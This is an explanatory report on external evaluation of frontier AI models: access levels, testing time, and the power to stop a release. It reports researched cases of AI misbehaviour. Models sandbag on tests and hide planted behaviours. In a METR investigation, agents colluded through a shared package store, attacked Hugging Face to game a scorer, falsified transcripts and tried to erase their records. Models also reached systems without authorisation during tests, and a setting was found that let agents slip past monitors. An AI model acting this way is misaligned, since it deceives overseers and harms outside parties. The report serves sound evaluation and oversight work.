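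The second phase also suggests that sponsors should pay finders for demonstrating a capability, whether or not the model was hiding it, which would avoid many of the game's false alarms. Baobab's score on the hard science questions rose by 10 points after it was trained on one correct answer, and the searchers kept wrongly accusing it of sandbagging. But someone who wants to know what Baobab can do doesn't need to know whether it was holding back, because the higher score is a more accurate measure of its ability either way. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove any sandbagging, without waiting for proof that there is some.

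Training can teach a model a new skill as well as bring out a hidden one, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. In one test, models played tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always played the same way. A model that had seen one winning game could repeat the moves, and most models scored nearly 100% after training. On the hacking challenges, training raised Oak's score by 35 points, while its password unlocked only 13. The finder would have to show that the improvement holds on tasks where copying the example doesn't help.

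Training on one test could also bring out skills on others. After the searchers trained Cedar on a correct answer to one of the hard science questions, its score rose by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points on tic-tac-toe. The same approach failed on Oak, probably because Oak sandbagged on only one test. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not raise the scores of any sandbagging model, although it had worked in some earlier studies. An evaluator who uses a helpful-only model therefore avoids refusals, but the model may still underperform.

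### Letting an AI model do the searching

People can play a round only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. These are habits and aims rather than capabilities. The hiding team also trained the models not to confess.

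The investigator, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens. It then makes ten guesses, and succeeds if any guess describes the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set, so their miss rates are much more reliable than those from a game with five models.

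The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used a second AI model to write many varied text fragments for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format, where its output might reveal something it had learned to hide in conversation.

Results varied widely around those averages. When the hiding team had planted the behaviour by training on documents that described it, and had used the milder of two methods to discourage confessions, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. When the hiding team had used example conversations and the harsher method, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. A searcher's miss rate therefore depends partly on the hiding team's methods, and an evaluator that advertised the 86.6% figure would make its searches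 look more reliable than they are.

Because its budget was fixed, the investigator couldn't stop early, but it could still use its effort badly. In some runs it received summaries of tests that an automated tool called Petri had already run. It then asked the model about a third as many questions as it did without the summaries, and in half of these runs it used the questions to follow up Petri's ideas. It got much better at spotting a model that deferred to users, succeeding in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60, and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Starting from a developer's own test report might distract human evaluators in the same way, although they might be harder to distract than a small AI model.

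Another tool altered the target model's internal activity to make it more honest. With this tool, the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false reports.

AuditBench can't measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behavior and wrong guesses aren't penalized. An investigator that always listed the ten most common faults would score higher than it should. An investigator could also get no credit for a correct observation, because the original model had some quirks that nobody planted.

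Some models used in these tests may also fail to show the behaviours planted in them. Before testing its own search method, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models for this problem. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and far more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed, and the search method then worked on all seven.

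Sheshadri and colleagues had checked their main set of models, built on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, and found that each showed its planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did. This was a less strict test than the later researchers used. If a planted behaviour hardly ever appears, an investigator that fails to report it hasn't missed much, and counting that as a miss makes the investigator look worse than it is. But excluding the faint cases, as the later researchers did, makes a method look better than it would on a model whose hidden behaviour is naturally faint.

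### Whether planted capabilities resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that a planted capability may be easier or harder to find than one a model hides on its own. There are decent arguments for both possibilities.

A model can learn a password lock quickly because it is a simple rule, and further training may undo it just as quickly. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their models had also practised the hidden skill to a high level, so it was probably easier to recover than a naturally hidden skill would be. They tested part of this worry on tiny models that applied simple functions to strings of digits. Models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it afterwards, but they all eventually unlocked with a small number of examples.

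A model with its own aims might also behave well during the extra training and go back to sandbagging elsewhere, which a password lock does not imitate.

Taylor and colleagues' hiding team trained Cedar to copy a weaker model's mistakes automatically. A model that had to work out when to underperform, on which questions and by how much might do so in written reasoning that a searcher could read. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, though they offer no strong assurance of this. Cedar is therefore a better stand-in for a model whose developer set out to fool evaluators than for one that underperforms without being trained to.

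In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) respond by making the hidden knowledge harder to uncover. They argue that a search method's success on a test model is weak evidence if a few rounds of questioning can defeat that model. Their models look for security flaws in code. The original model found about 71% of the difficult flaws, while a smaller model acting as the overseer found about 8%. The hiding team trained the larger model to report flaws that the overseer would probably find anyway and keep quiet about the others. The model still identified the hidden flaws in its private reasoning, which the searchers couldn't see, so the organisers knew that it hadn't lost the skill.

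In Finke and colleagues' comparison, further training brought out the hidden capabilities of password-locked models, even when the training material was unrelated. Training on answers written in the style of a pirate had worked on earlier test models, but it failed on the strongest new model, although the hiding team hadn't prepared that model for pirate-style training specifically. Ten rounds of questioning by the smaller model also failed. The researchers rate the strongest model as only partly resistant to training overall and think stronger methods might succeed.

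This weakens the conclusion from the 2024 and 2025 experiments that further training will generally recover a hidden skill. It doesn't overturn Taylor and colleagues' result, because training on correct answers to the difficult cases exposed Cedar, and none of the search methods in the comparison used such training. But the overseer in this setting can rarely produce a correct answer, so it couldn't use that method without help. An evaluator looking for a capability beyond its staff's expertise would have the same problem.

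The searchers' mistakes probably carry over to real testing better than their successes. They suspected Yew because they had the wrong expectations of it, and cleared Oak because they hadn't run the right test. Neither mistake depended much on how the hiding team had planted anything, but the success of a single training example may depend heavily on the kind of lock.

These games also leave out a common way to miss a capability, which is to test a model without the tools it needs to show it. Until the Naptime scaffold, nobody had built the tools that brought out GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit buffer overflows, though the model wasn't concealing it. Greenblatt and colleagues say that password-locked models test only whether a method can recover what some prompt would already reveal, and may be a poor guide to what a model could do with better tools. A searching team could therefore catch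 every sandbagging model in a game like Taylor and colleagues' and still miss a capability that appears only with better tools.

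## The access and time evaluators need, and what they get

Evaluators can build better tools for a model only if the developer gives them enough access and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that both vary widely between evaluations and that there was no common way to describe the differences. They proposed three access levels. With AL1, or black-box access, evaluators can question the model and read its answers but can't see inside it. AL2, or grey-box access, adds a partial view of the inside and permission to train the model further. AL3, or white-box access, gives them full access.

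| Level | What evaluators can do | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model before release, with refusals and filters removed, and read its reasoning | Its standing instructions and tools, the dangerous topics in its training data, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also train it on their own data, and see how likely it thinks each next token is | Also how the internal tests worked | At least 20 business days |
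| AL3 | Also read and alter its internal activity, and choose what further training rewards | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

### What each level can rule out

Evaluators without even AL1 have to wait for the release and test the product customers use. Its safeguards may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may keep evaluators from running enough tests. Anything they find comes too late to affect the decision to release.

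At AL1, evaluators can try most of the methods on AISI's list, such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts. The developer also supplies a helpful-only model and lets evaluators switch off the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, because otherwise finding nothing might only mean that the safeguards had worked. Evaluators who still find nothing can report that skilled people using ordinary methods, within a stated budget, couldn't get the model to do the task. This is useful evidence about misuse by customers, who will have less freedom than the evaluators did, but weak evidence about a model that sandbags, since removing refusals did nothing to expose the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game.

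Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning can often tell why it failed. A model that doesn't produce a working exploit may have refused, misread the task or run out of ideas, and it gets the same score in each case. If evaluators know the cause was a refusal or a misreading, they can do something about it.

At AL2, evaluators can also report that a model still failed after they trained it on correct solutions to similar tasks. They need at least this level of access to claim that a model isn't hiding a skill, because training was what exposed Cedar. They also need it to test a model that customers will be able to retrain, either through the developer's service or by downloading it, because an AL1 test would leave out something ordinary users can do.

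Seeing the model's probabilities also greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only collect answers would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probability of each token can multiply them to get the answer's probability from a single pass. This works best for short answers with few possible wordings. A long hacking task can succeed in too many ways for anyone to add up their probabilities.

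AL3 lets evaluators search for internal changes that bring out behaviour no prompt produces, and use probes to look for signs of deception. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate results, but their evidence comes from models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Taylor and colleagues' searchers had the models' weights from the start but made little progress until they could train the models. That is only one game, but it suggests that moving evaluators from AL1 to AL2 may matter more than moving them from AL2 to AL3.

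Information from the developer's staff can save evaluators from searching in the wrong place. If the developer removed most virology from the training data, for example, evaluators might spend less time on simple questions about viruses and more on whether further training restores the knowledge. Information about internal tests can range from a general statement to full transcripts. In 2025, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. A statement like that can reassure evaluators that they haven't missed something the developer found, but it doesn't show whether the developer searched well. Full transcripts might show whether a low score came from a real limit in the model or a poor test. Evaluators would probably do better to read them after their own first search, to avoid being distracted as the AI investigator in AuditBench was.

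### Time and computing power

Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators who get one to three weeks can often identify only obvious problems. These evaluators rely on public benchmarks and their existing tools because they usually lack the time to design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat a test that failed.

In the first section's example, the chance that the capability was there fell from 50% to 37% after five days without a find, and to 11% after 20 days. This assumes that the testers start searching on the first morning. If they instead spend the first three days getting the model to work with their tools, a five-day window leaves two days for searching, and finding nothing lowers the chance only to 45%. A 20-day window leaves 17 days, and finding nothing lowers the chance to 14%. The longer window therefore allows more than eight times as much searching, although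 it is only four times as long.

A short window also limits how much computing evaluators can use, even if somebody else pays for it. Suppose they want to give a model 20 attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. The tests could use up to 100 billion tokens. Developers set rate limits, which cap the number of tokens a user can process each minute. At 40 million tokens a minute, processing that many would take about 42 hours. At 4 million, it would take more than 17 days, so evaluators with one week would have to cut the number of tasks, the number of attempts or the token budget.

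Cutting the token budget can make scores misleading. In AISI's earlier figures, models solved some tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. Evaluators may still be tempted to cut the budget because every task gets a score either way. AISI also found that raising the cap changed how fast AI seemed to be improving. This would happen if, for example, newer models made better use of long runs than older ones. A test with a low cap would then understate the newest model's abilities the most, and its developer might wrongly conclude that it was about as capable as the last one.

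AISI has released a tool called optstop that could help evaluators spread a limited budget. It keeps running a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. Evaluators still have to decide for themselves whether to try another method.

### What the EU asks for, and what evaluators get

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. Under Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models, developers that sign up promise evaluators "adequate access", including to a model's internal activity and reasoning "as appropriate". They also promise access to the versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only model.

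The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Evaluators should have time to design or adapt their tests, fix them, run them and analyse the results. They should also have "adequate compute budgets" for long and repeated runs, and engineers to find the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is.

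Most of these terms are open to interpretation. The Code gives 20 days only as an example, so a developer that allowed five wouldn't automatically break it, but would have to explain why five were enough. The rule on elicitation is stricter, because evaluators must at least match the methods that people misusing the model could use. A developer would find it hard to defend a low token cap if attackers could pay for many more tokens.

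Developers that sign the Code must bring in outside evaluators unless they searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They can show that a model is as safe partly through its scores on lightweight benchmarks. If those benchmarks have low token caps, they may hide an improvement and help a more dangerous model qualify for the exception. The Code tells developers to allow a wide margin for measurement error, which should catch some of these cases.

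Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least AL1. They match AL2 to what the Code calls the state of the art and AL3 to its "more innovative" methods. Evaluators have often had much less time than any of these levels would give them.

| Evaluator | What they examined | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Claude Sonnet 4, before its release in 2025 | 1 week | Below white-box |
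| Apollo Research and AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its release in 2025 | Less than a week | Below white-box |
| One METR employee | Some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, March 2026 | 3 weeks | On site, with the live systems |
| Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research | OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, July and August 2026 | 6 days | On site, with records of the agents' reasoning but not the main model |

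Only the first two rows are tests of a model before release. Sonnet 4 came out shortly before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 came out shortly after. A team of four working for a week puts in about 160 hours. Taylor and colleagues' searchers had the same amount of time in the phase where they did so badly, but they had to spread it over five models.

Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. Developers have been more generous with some kinds of access. OpenAI has let outsiders train a model on their own data and see token probabilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given government evaluators several versions of their safety filters to attack. Charnock and colleagues cite these precedents to argue that developers could already provide AL2.

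Even with good access to a model, evaluators still rely on the developer's word for other things, such as whether customers will get the version they tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a separate four-step scale for how much auditors must take on trust, with less trust needed at each higher step. It places the best current practice on the lowest step. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

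### Six days at OpenAI

The fullest public account of evaluators working with limited access and time concerns an incident that had already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to exploit a specified software flaw. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

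METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, went to OpenAI's offices to examine what the agents had done and why. OpenAI and the investigators originally planned two days on site at the end of July. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and they returned for two more days in the middle of the month.

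On the first two visits, the evaluators worked with about 285 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the sample probably over-represented agents that took part in it. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the public account would have been based on less than a quarter of those transcripts.

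With more time, the investigators also corrected simple misunderstandings. They had thought "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage of a large project. They learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had given the others hundreds of assignments.

With the fuller data, they could check how much was still missing. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. An evaluator who can do this kind of check doesn't have to rely on the developer's claim that a dataset is complete.

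Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, since most were extremely long, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. This took roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. If the average transcript was 5 million tokens long, reading them all once would have taken almost three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. The computing was worth an average of some $67,000 a day, more than 30 times the finder's total daily costs in the earlier examples. None of the jailbreak prizes described above would have covered the cost for an outsider who had to pay it.

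The AI readers were fast but unreliable. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported made-up differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR didn't see the model lie in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

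Some agents had also learned to falsify their transcripts. An agent could make the record show one command while it ran another. An automated search found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale, and the investigators know that the search missed some cases. Other agents tried to erase parts of their records. The investigators found no sign that any had succeeded, although a successful erasure might have left no sign. They did have indirect evidence that none had succeeded. The agents had discussed their attempts on the message board and kept failing, and an agent able to erase its records completely would probably have left some partly successful attempts behind. Evaluators who had seen only the final actions, without the reasoning and the messages, could not have made that argument.

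The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. It was a research model that OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but couldn't rerun the test under different conditions. For example, they couldn't give the same model only solvable tasks, which would have been an obvious way to check METR's view that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw.

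The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to ask OpenAI for data, and they interviewed nine of its researchers to find out what the data meant. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the period up to 13 July. It left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

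METR praised OpenAI for sharing so much and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI for demanding extremely restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary. Both views are reasonable. OpenAI gave the investigators far more than it had promised at the start, but each extension depended on another invitation.

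The attack also shows how much a short test can miss. The first agents in the investigators' data started work on the evening of 7 July. One of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, about 80 hours later, after many others had shared what they had learned. A test that stopped each agent after a day, or ran a hundred agents instead of tens of thousands, might never have revealed that these models could do this by working together. An evaluator with one week of access could have completed one such run, but would have had little time to understand the result and no time to repeat it.

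### Why developers limit access

Developers have good reason to protect a model's weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Even partial access can leak information. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and design, and seeing its internal activity makes this reverse engineering easier. Evaluators who work remotely also need passwords or keys, which an attacker could steal more easily from a small nonprofit than from a large company.

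An evaluator who works with several developers might also remember one company's methods and carry them to another without meaning to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators inside a company may overhear conversations unrelated to their work, and that employees may tell them more over lunch than they would put in writing.

Successful searches produce hazardous information. A red team that gets a model to help with a biological weapon ends up with the prompts, the training examples and perhaps the answers. A thief could use these to do harm even if the model stayed secure. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model for a real cyberattack.

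Developers had another reason for caution in 2026, when models under test repeatedly reached computers they weren't supposed to touch. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cyber tests, and one of Meta's models compromised another company. The tests in all these cases had weak or badly configured barriers. Outside evaluators can make the same mistakes. During a routine cyber test at AISI, agents took what AISI called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the models involved, attempted a software supply-chain attack. AISI published an account of its new security measures on 1 October and said some work remained.

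These incidents make it harder to argue that a developer should send its most capable model to anyone qualified to test it. The charitable funder Coefficient Giving had already warned that stricter security requirements would make it harder for outside evaluators to get access. But the incidents also strengthen the case for outside scrutiny, because most of them happened in tests that developers had set up themselves.

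Several arrangements would let evaluators see more without letting them take any material away. In structured access, the model stays on the developer's servers and evaluators send it instructions, including instructions to train it or measure its internal activity. This would cover most of AL2 and some of AL3. Secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments that keep each party's information hidden from the other, might eventually cover more, but Charnock and colleagues think the enclaves first need to become more efficient and easier to run. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share, although METR's experience with its AI readers is a reason to be wary of relying on this.

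Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* takes much of its advice from industries that have long hosted inspectors. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable offices inside the banks they examine and can read the relevant systems but not change them. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't remove copies. A developer could similarly vet evaluators, give them company laptops, log what they open and keep them away from unrelated projects. Appendix 4 of the Code already calls for background checks on contractors who might get access to an unreleased model's weights.

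Cooling-off periods could help protect some of the trade secrets that evaluators remember. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for certain banks they supervised. Evaluators who had to wait before joining a rival developer might pose less risk to trade secrets than the developer's own staff, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

On-site work has already uncovered problems that a remote evaluator would probably have missed. The METR employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic found that changing one setting made Anthropic's systems misclassify its agents' activity, so that its monitors were much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. This was a test of safeguards rather than of a model's capabilities, but capability evaluators could benefit similarly from seeing the scaffolds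 that a developer's own engineers use.

To stop a model from escaping, evaluators need networks with no route to the outside, someone watching the agents as they work, and a way to shut them down quickly. Locked rooms don't help with this. Vetting takes time and rules people out, so a developer that relied on it heavily might end up with a few trusted evaluators who all search in similar ways.

The security arguments support some limits much better than others. The risk of theft is a good reason not to let evaluators download a model's weights, and the risk from hazardous findings is a good reason to control what they take home. Neither is much of a reason to deny them access to a helpful-only model or further training on the developer's own servers. Both are even weaker reasons for a short access period, since a vetted evaluator with a company laptop poses only slightly more risk on the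 twentieth day than on the fifth.

The one technical objection to long windows that Charnock and colleagues mention is that the model may change so much in 20 business days that evaluators test the wrong version. Evaluators could reduce this problem by repeating their most informative tests on the final version, if the developer gave them a few days to do it. The other advantages Charnock and colleagues list for short windows are that developers can meet their release dates and tie up staff for less time.

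## Who decides that testing is over, and what follows from a finding

A developer that promises evaluators 20 days with a model can still release it on day 10, leaving them to test a product that people already use. The evaluators' influence depends on whether they can continue testing, demand more access, publish, escalate a concern to the developer's board or a government, and delay the release. They may have some of these powers without the others.

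### Five powers, one at a time

An evaluator that may test for as long as it likes but has no other power cannot stop the developer from releasing the model before testing is finished. In the earlier example, each day of testing has a 10% chance of finding a capability that is present. If the developer releases a dangerous model after seven days, there is a 48% chance that the evaluator has not yet found the capability. An evaluator that continues until day 44 will almost certainly find it, but by then customers will have had the model for weeks. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could still add safeguards or withdraw it, but it could do neither to copies that people have already downloaded.

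A right to more access is of little use to evaluators who don't have time to use it. If they get permission to train a model only on the last afternoon of testing, they probably won't learn much from it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant requests for relevant information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they tell the evaluator that reason. An evaluator that can't insist on getting the information could then at least report what it couldn't examine.

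Publishing a finding relies on other people, such as customers, journalists and regulators, to act on it, and they may not. It can put pressure on a developer to delay a release only if the report comes out before the release. The most dangerous findings are also awkward to publish, because the details that would convince a sceptical reader could help an attacker.

Charnock and colleagues describe four arrangements for escalating a concern: no formal procedure, or escalation to a named senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, or a government body. METR's three-week assessment at Anthropic seems to have had no formal procedure. Anthropic fixed one serious bug within 24 hours of hearing about it, but METR's report doesn't describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused. Charnock and colleagues favour starting with the named employee,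 taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board, and going to a government only in exceptional cases.

That ladder works only if somebody on it can stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety rules of 12 developers and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer's. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Developers may do better in practice than their published rules suggest, but an evaluator often can't tell from the rules whom it would need to convince.

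The power to delay a release is also weak by itself. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a council to screen drugs. The council could refuse to endorse a drug but couldn't ask for more research, according to *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019). An AI evaluator that could block a release but not ask for more tests would see only the tests that the developer chose to run. It would have to approve models on thin evidence or block them without knowing whether they are dangerous.

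The most useful combination is probably the power to continue testing and the power to delay a model's release. Different bodies could hold these powers. For example, a regulator could delay the release while an independent evaluator keeps testing.

### When the developer decides when to stop

A developer can gain from controlling when testing stops, even if it shares every result. In *A Theory of Influence* (2005), later published as *Influence through ignorance* (2007), Brocas and Carrillo worked out how large this gain can be. In one of their examples, every member of a hiring committee hears the same discussion, but the chair can call a vote as soon as the discussion favours the candidate he wants.

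Suppose a regulator starts out 50% sure that a model is safe and will allow its release once she is two-thirds sure. Each test moves her confidence slightly up or down. The developer wants to release the model whether or not it is safe, and pays nothing for testing. The developer's best plan is to stop as soon as her confidence reaches two-thirds. If her confidence falls, the developer keeps testing in the hope of better results, until she is practically certain that the model is dangerous.

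On average, honest evidence can't change her confidence. The chance of reaching two-thirds, multiplied by two-thirds, must therefore equal the 50% she started with, so she allows the release 75% of the time. A third of the models she allows are dangerous, which means that out of 100 models she allows 25 dangerous ones, half of all the dangerous models. If she had controlled the testing and continued until she was almost certain, she would have allowed almost none of them.

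| Confidence the regulator requires | Share of all models released | Share of dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 56% | 11% |
| 99% | 51% | 1% |

More accurate tests don't change these figures, provided that each test still moves her confidence only a little. She reaches the threshold sooner, but the same share of dangerous models gets through. The earlier example gives nearly the same result. After seven days without a find, an observer is 68% sure that the model is safe, and 48% of dangerous models get through.

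The regulator can't correct for this by being suspicious, because the developer knows no more than she does about what the next test would show. In the model, a developer gains nothing by gathering evidence privately, as long as the regulator can verify what it shows her, because she assumes the worst about anything it withholds. Henry and Ottaviani point out that she can only do this if she knows how long the research lasted, which is a good reason for safety reports to include the duration.

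She does better if she can restart the research herself. Brocas and Carrillo suppose that she can pay to learn the truth. If this costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth to her, she will pay unless she is already at least 90% sure. The developer therefore prefers to keep testing until she is 90% sure, and the share of dangerous models released falls from 50% to 11%. She never has to pay for the research. No AI evaluator can buy certainty, so the real effect would be smaller, but an evaluator that is ready to test could improve a developer's own testing even in years when nobody asks it to test. According to a University of Southern California news release, competition between sources of information also reduces the gain from stopping early and can sometimes eliminate it.

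The outcome also depends on which kinds of release the regulator allows. Suppose she will also allow a restricted release when she is only one-third sure that the model is safe, and the developer values a restricted release more than half as much as a full one. The developer then stops testing when her confidence reaches either one-third or two-thirds. It gets a full release half the time and a restricted one the other half, and she never blocks a model. On average, she does no better than if she had allowed a restricted release without testing.

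If the scale were more gradual, so that the sales she allowed rose in exact proportion to her confidence, the possible gain and loss from another test would cancel out, and the developer would gain nothing by choosing when to stop testing.

### When the approver can ask for more

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the company seeking approval pays for the research, and delay hurts both the company and the regulator. They compare three arrangements, which they relate to the history of American drug regulation. At first, companies could present their evidence and ask for a decision. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained the power to ask for more data as a result of a 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed about 106 people. After thalidomide caused birth defects, amendments in 1962 let the FDA set standards before the research began.

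| Arrangement | Harmful products approved | Good products abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks once, and the approver says yes or no | Most | Fewest |
| The approver commits to a standard in advance | Fewer | More |
| The approver can always ask for more | Fewest | Most |

An approver who can always ask for more tests tends to do so, because somebody else pays for them. Companies expect this and give up sooner when early results are bad, so some good products never reach the market. If the approver can instead commit to a standard in advance, she chooses a lower one to persuade companies to keep testing. In the model, this commitment leaves both the approver and the company better off.

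This is a reason to limit even an honest evaluator's power to continue testing. But the model assumes that a company has to persuade someone else before it can sell its product. An AI developer that makes its own release decisions is also the approver, so it can stop testing and release its AI model even if an outside evaluator has been given more time.

### Choosing a stopping rule

Charnock and colleagues compare fixed, flexible and continuous assessments. They focus mainly on how developers use AI inside the company rather than on tests before release, but the trade-offs are similar.

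A fixed testing period lets both sides plan their staff and costs, but it is hard to choose the length before the evaluators understand the system. A deadline may also discourage them from following up an unexpected result, since that could leave too little time for the planned tests.

A flexible assessment continues until the evaluators have met agreed criteria. To keep it from running indefinitely, the evaluators and the developer could set a maximum length or require both to agree to any extension. For capability tests, a maximum length seems better, because a developer that has to agree to an extension can end the search when the result suits it.

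Evaluators could also stay permanently. American nuclear plants each have at least two resident government inspectors, and bank supervisors keep a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Permanent evaluators don't have to learn the developer's systems again each time, and they can check whether a fix still works months later. They may also become too friendly with the people they assess, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that co-workers based elsewhere review the evaluators' findings. They recommend continuous assessment because AI systems change so quickly. But an assessment with no end date can't determine when a particular model has been tested enough to release.

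For that, the parties need a standard for how much testing is enough. Suppose they agree to stop when the chance that the capability is present falls below 5%. In the running example, this takes 28 days of searching without a find. If the evaluators lose three days to technical problems, they finish on day 31 without having to ask for an extension. If trials with planted capabilities show that their daily chance of a find is really 5%, they need 58 days of searching.

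The developer and the evaluator may disagree about those probabilities, and the developer gains from an optimistic estimate of how well the search works. A list of required methods would be easier to check. It could require evaluators to train the model on each kind of task and to raise the token budget until scores level off. In the sandbagging game described earlier, the searchers cleared Oak without training it on the hacking challenges. Under such a list, they would have had to record that test as unfinished.

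A clean result should also expire, because a new scaffold can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. Charnock and colleagues consider assessments at the developer's discretion, at regular intervals, after specified events, and without warning. A developer that controls the timing can choose moments when it expects good results. A regular schedule prevents this, but an important change may go untested until the next visit. Events are a sensible trigger for capability tests, and could include a large improvement in the model, access to new tools, or a bigger computing budget for each task. Evaluators would usually have to rely on the developer to report these events, so occasional unannounced checks would still be useful.

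### If testing is unfinished, the model counts as capable

Someone also has to decide what happens when testing ends before it meets the standard. Developers usually release the model if nobody has found the capability. The opposite default is to treat the model as having the capability until testing is complete. The developer could still release it, but only with the safeguards the capability would require.

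This removes the gain from stopping early. Suppose the standard is 99% confidence that the capability is absent, which takes 44 days of testing in the running example. A developer that stops after five days has an 80% chance of finding nothing. Under the usual default, it could then release the model without extra safeguards, but under the opposite default it would still need them. If it completes the 44 days, it has about a 50.5% chance of finding nothing and avoiding the safeguards. So if avoiding them would save it $10 million, it could justify spending up to about $5 million on testing, including the cost of delay. It also has a reason to pay for better tests, because they would reach the standard sooner.

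OpenAI has taken a similar approach at least twice. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because of that uncertainty, it treated the system as "High" for biological and chemical risks, the level below Critical, and turned on the corresponding safeguards.

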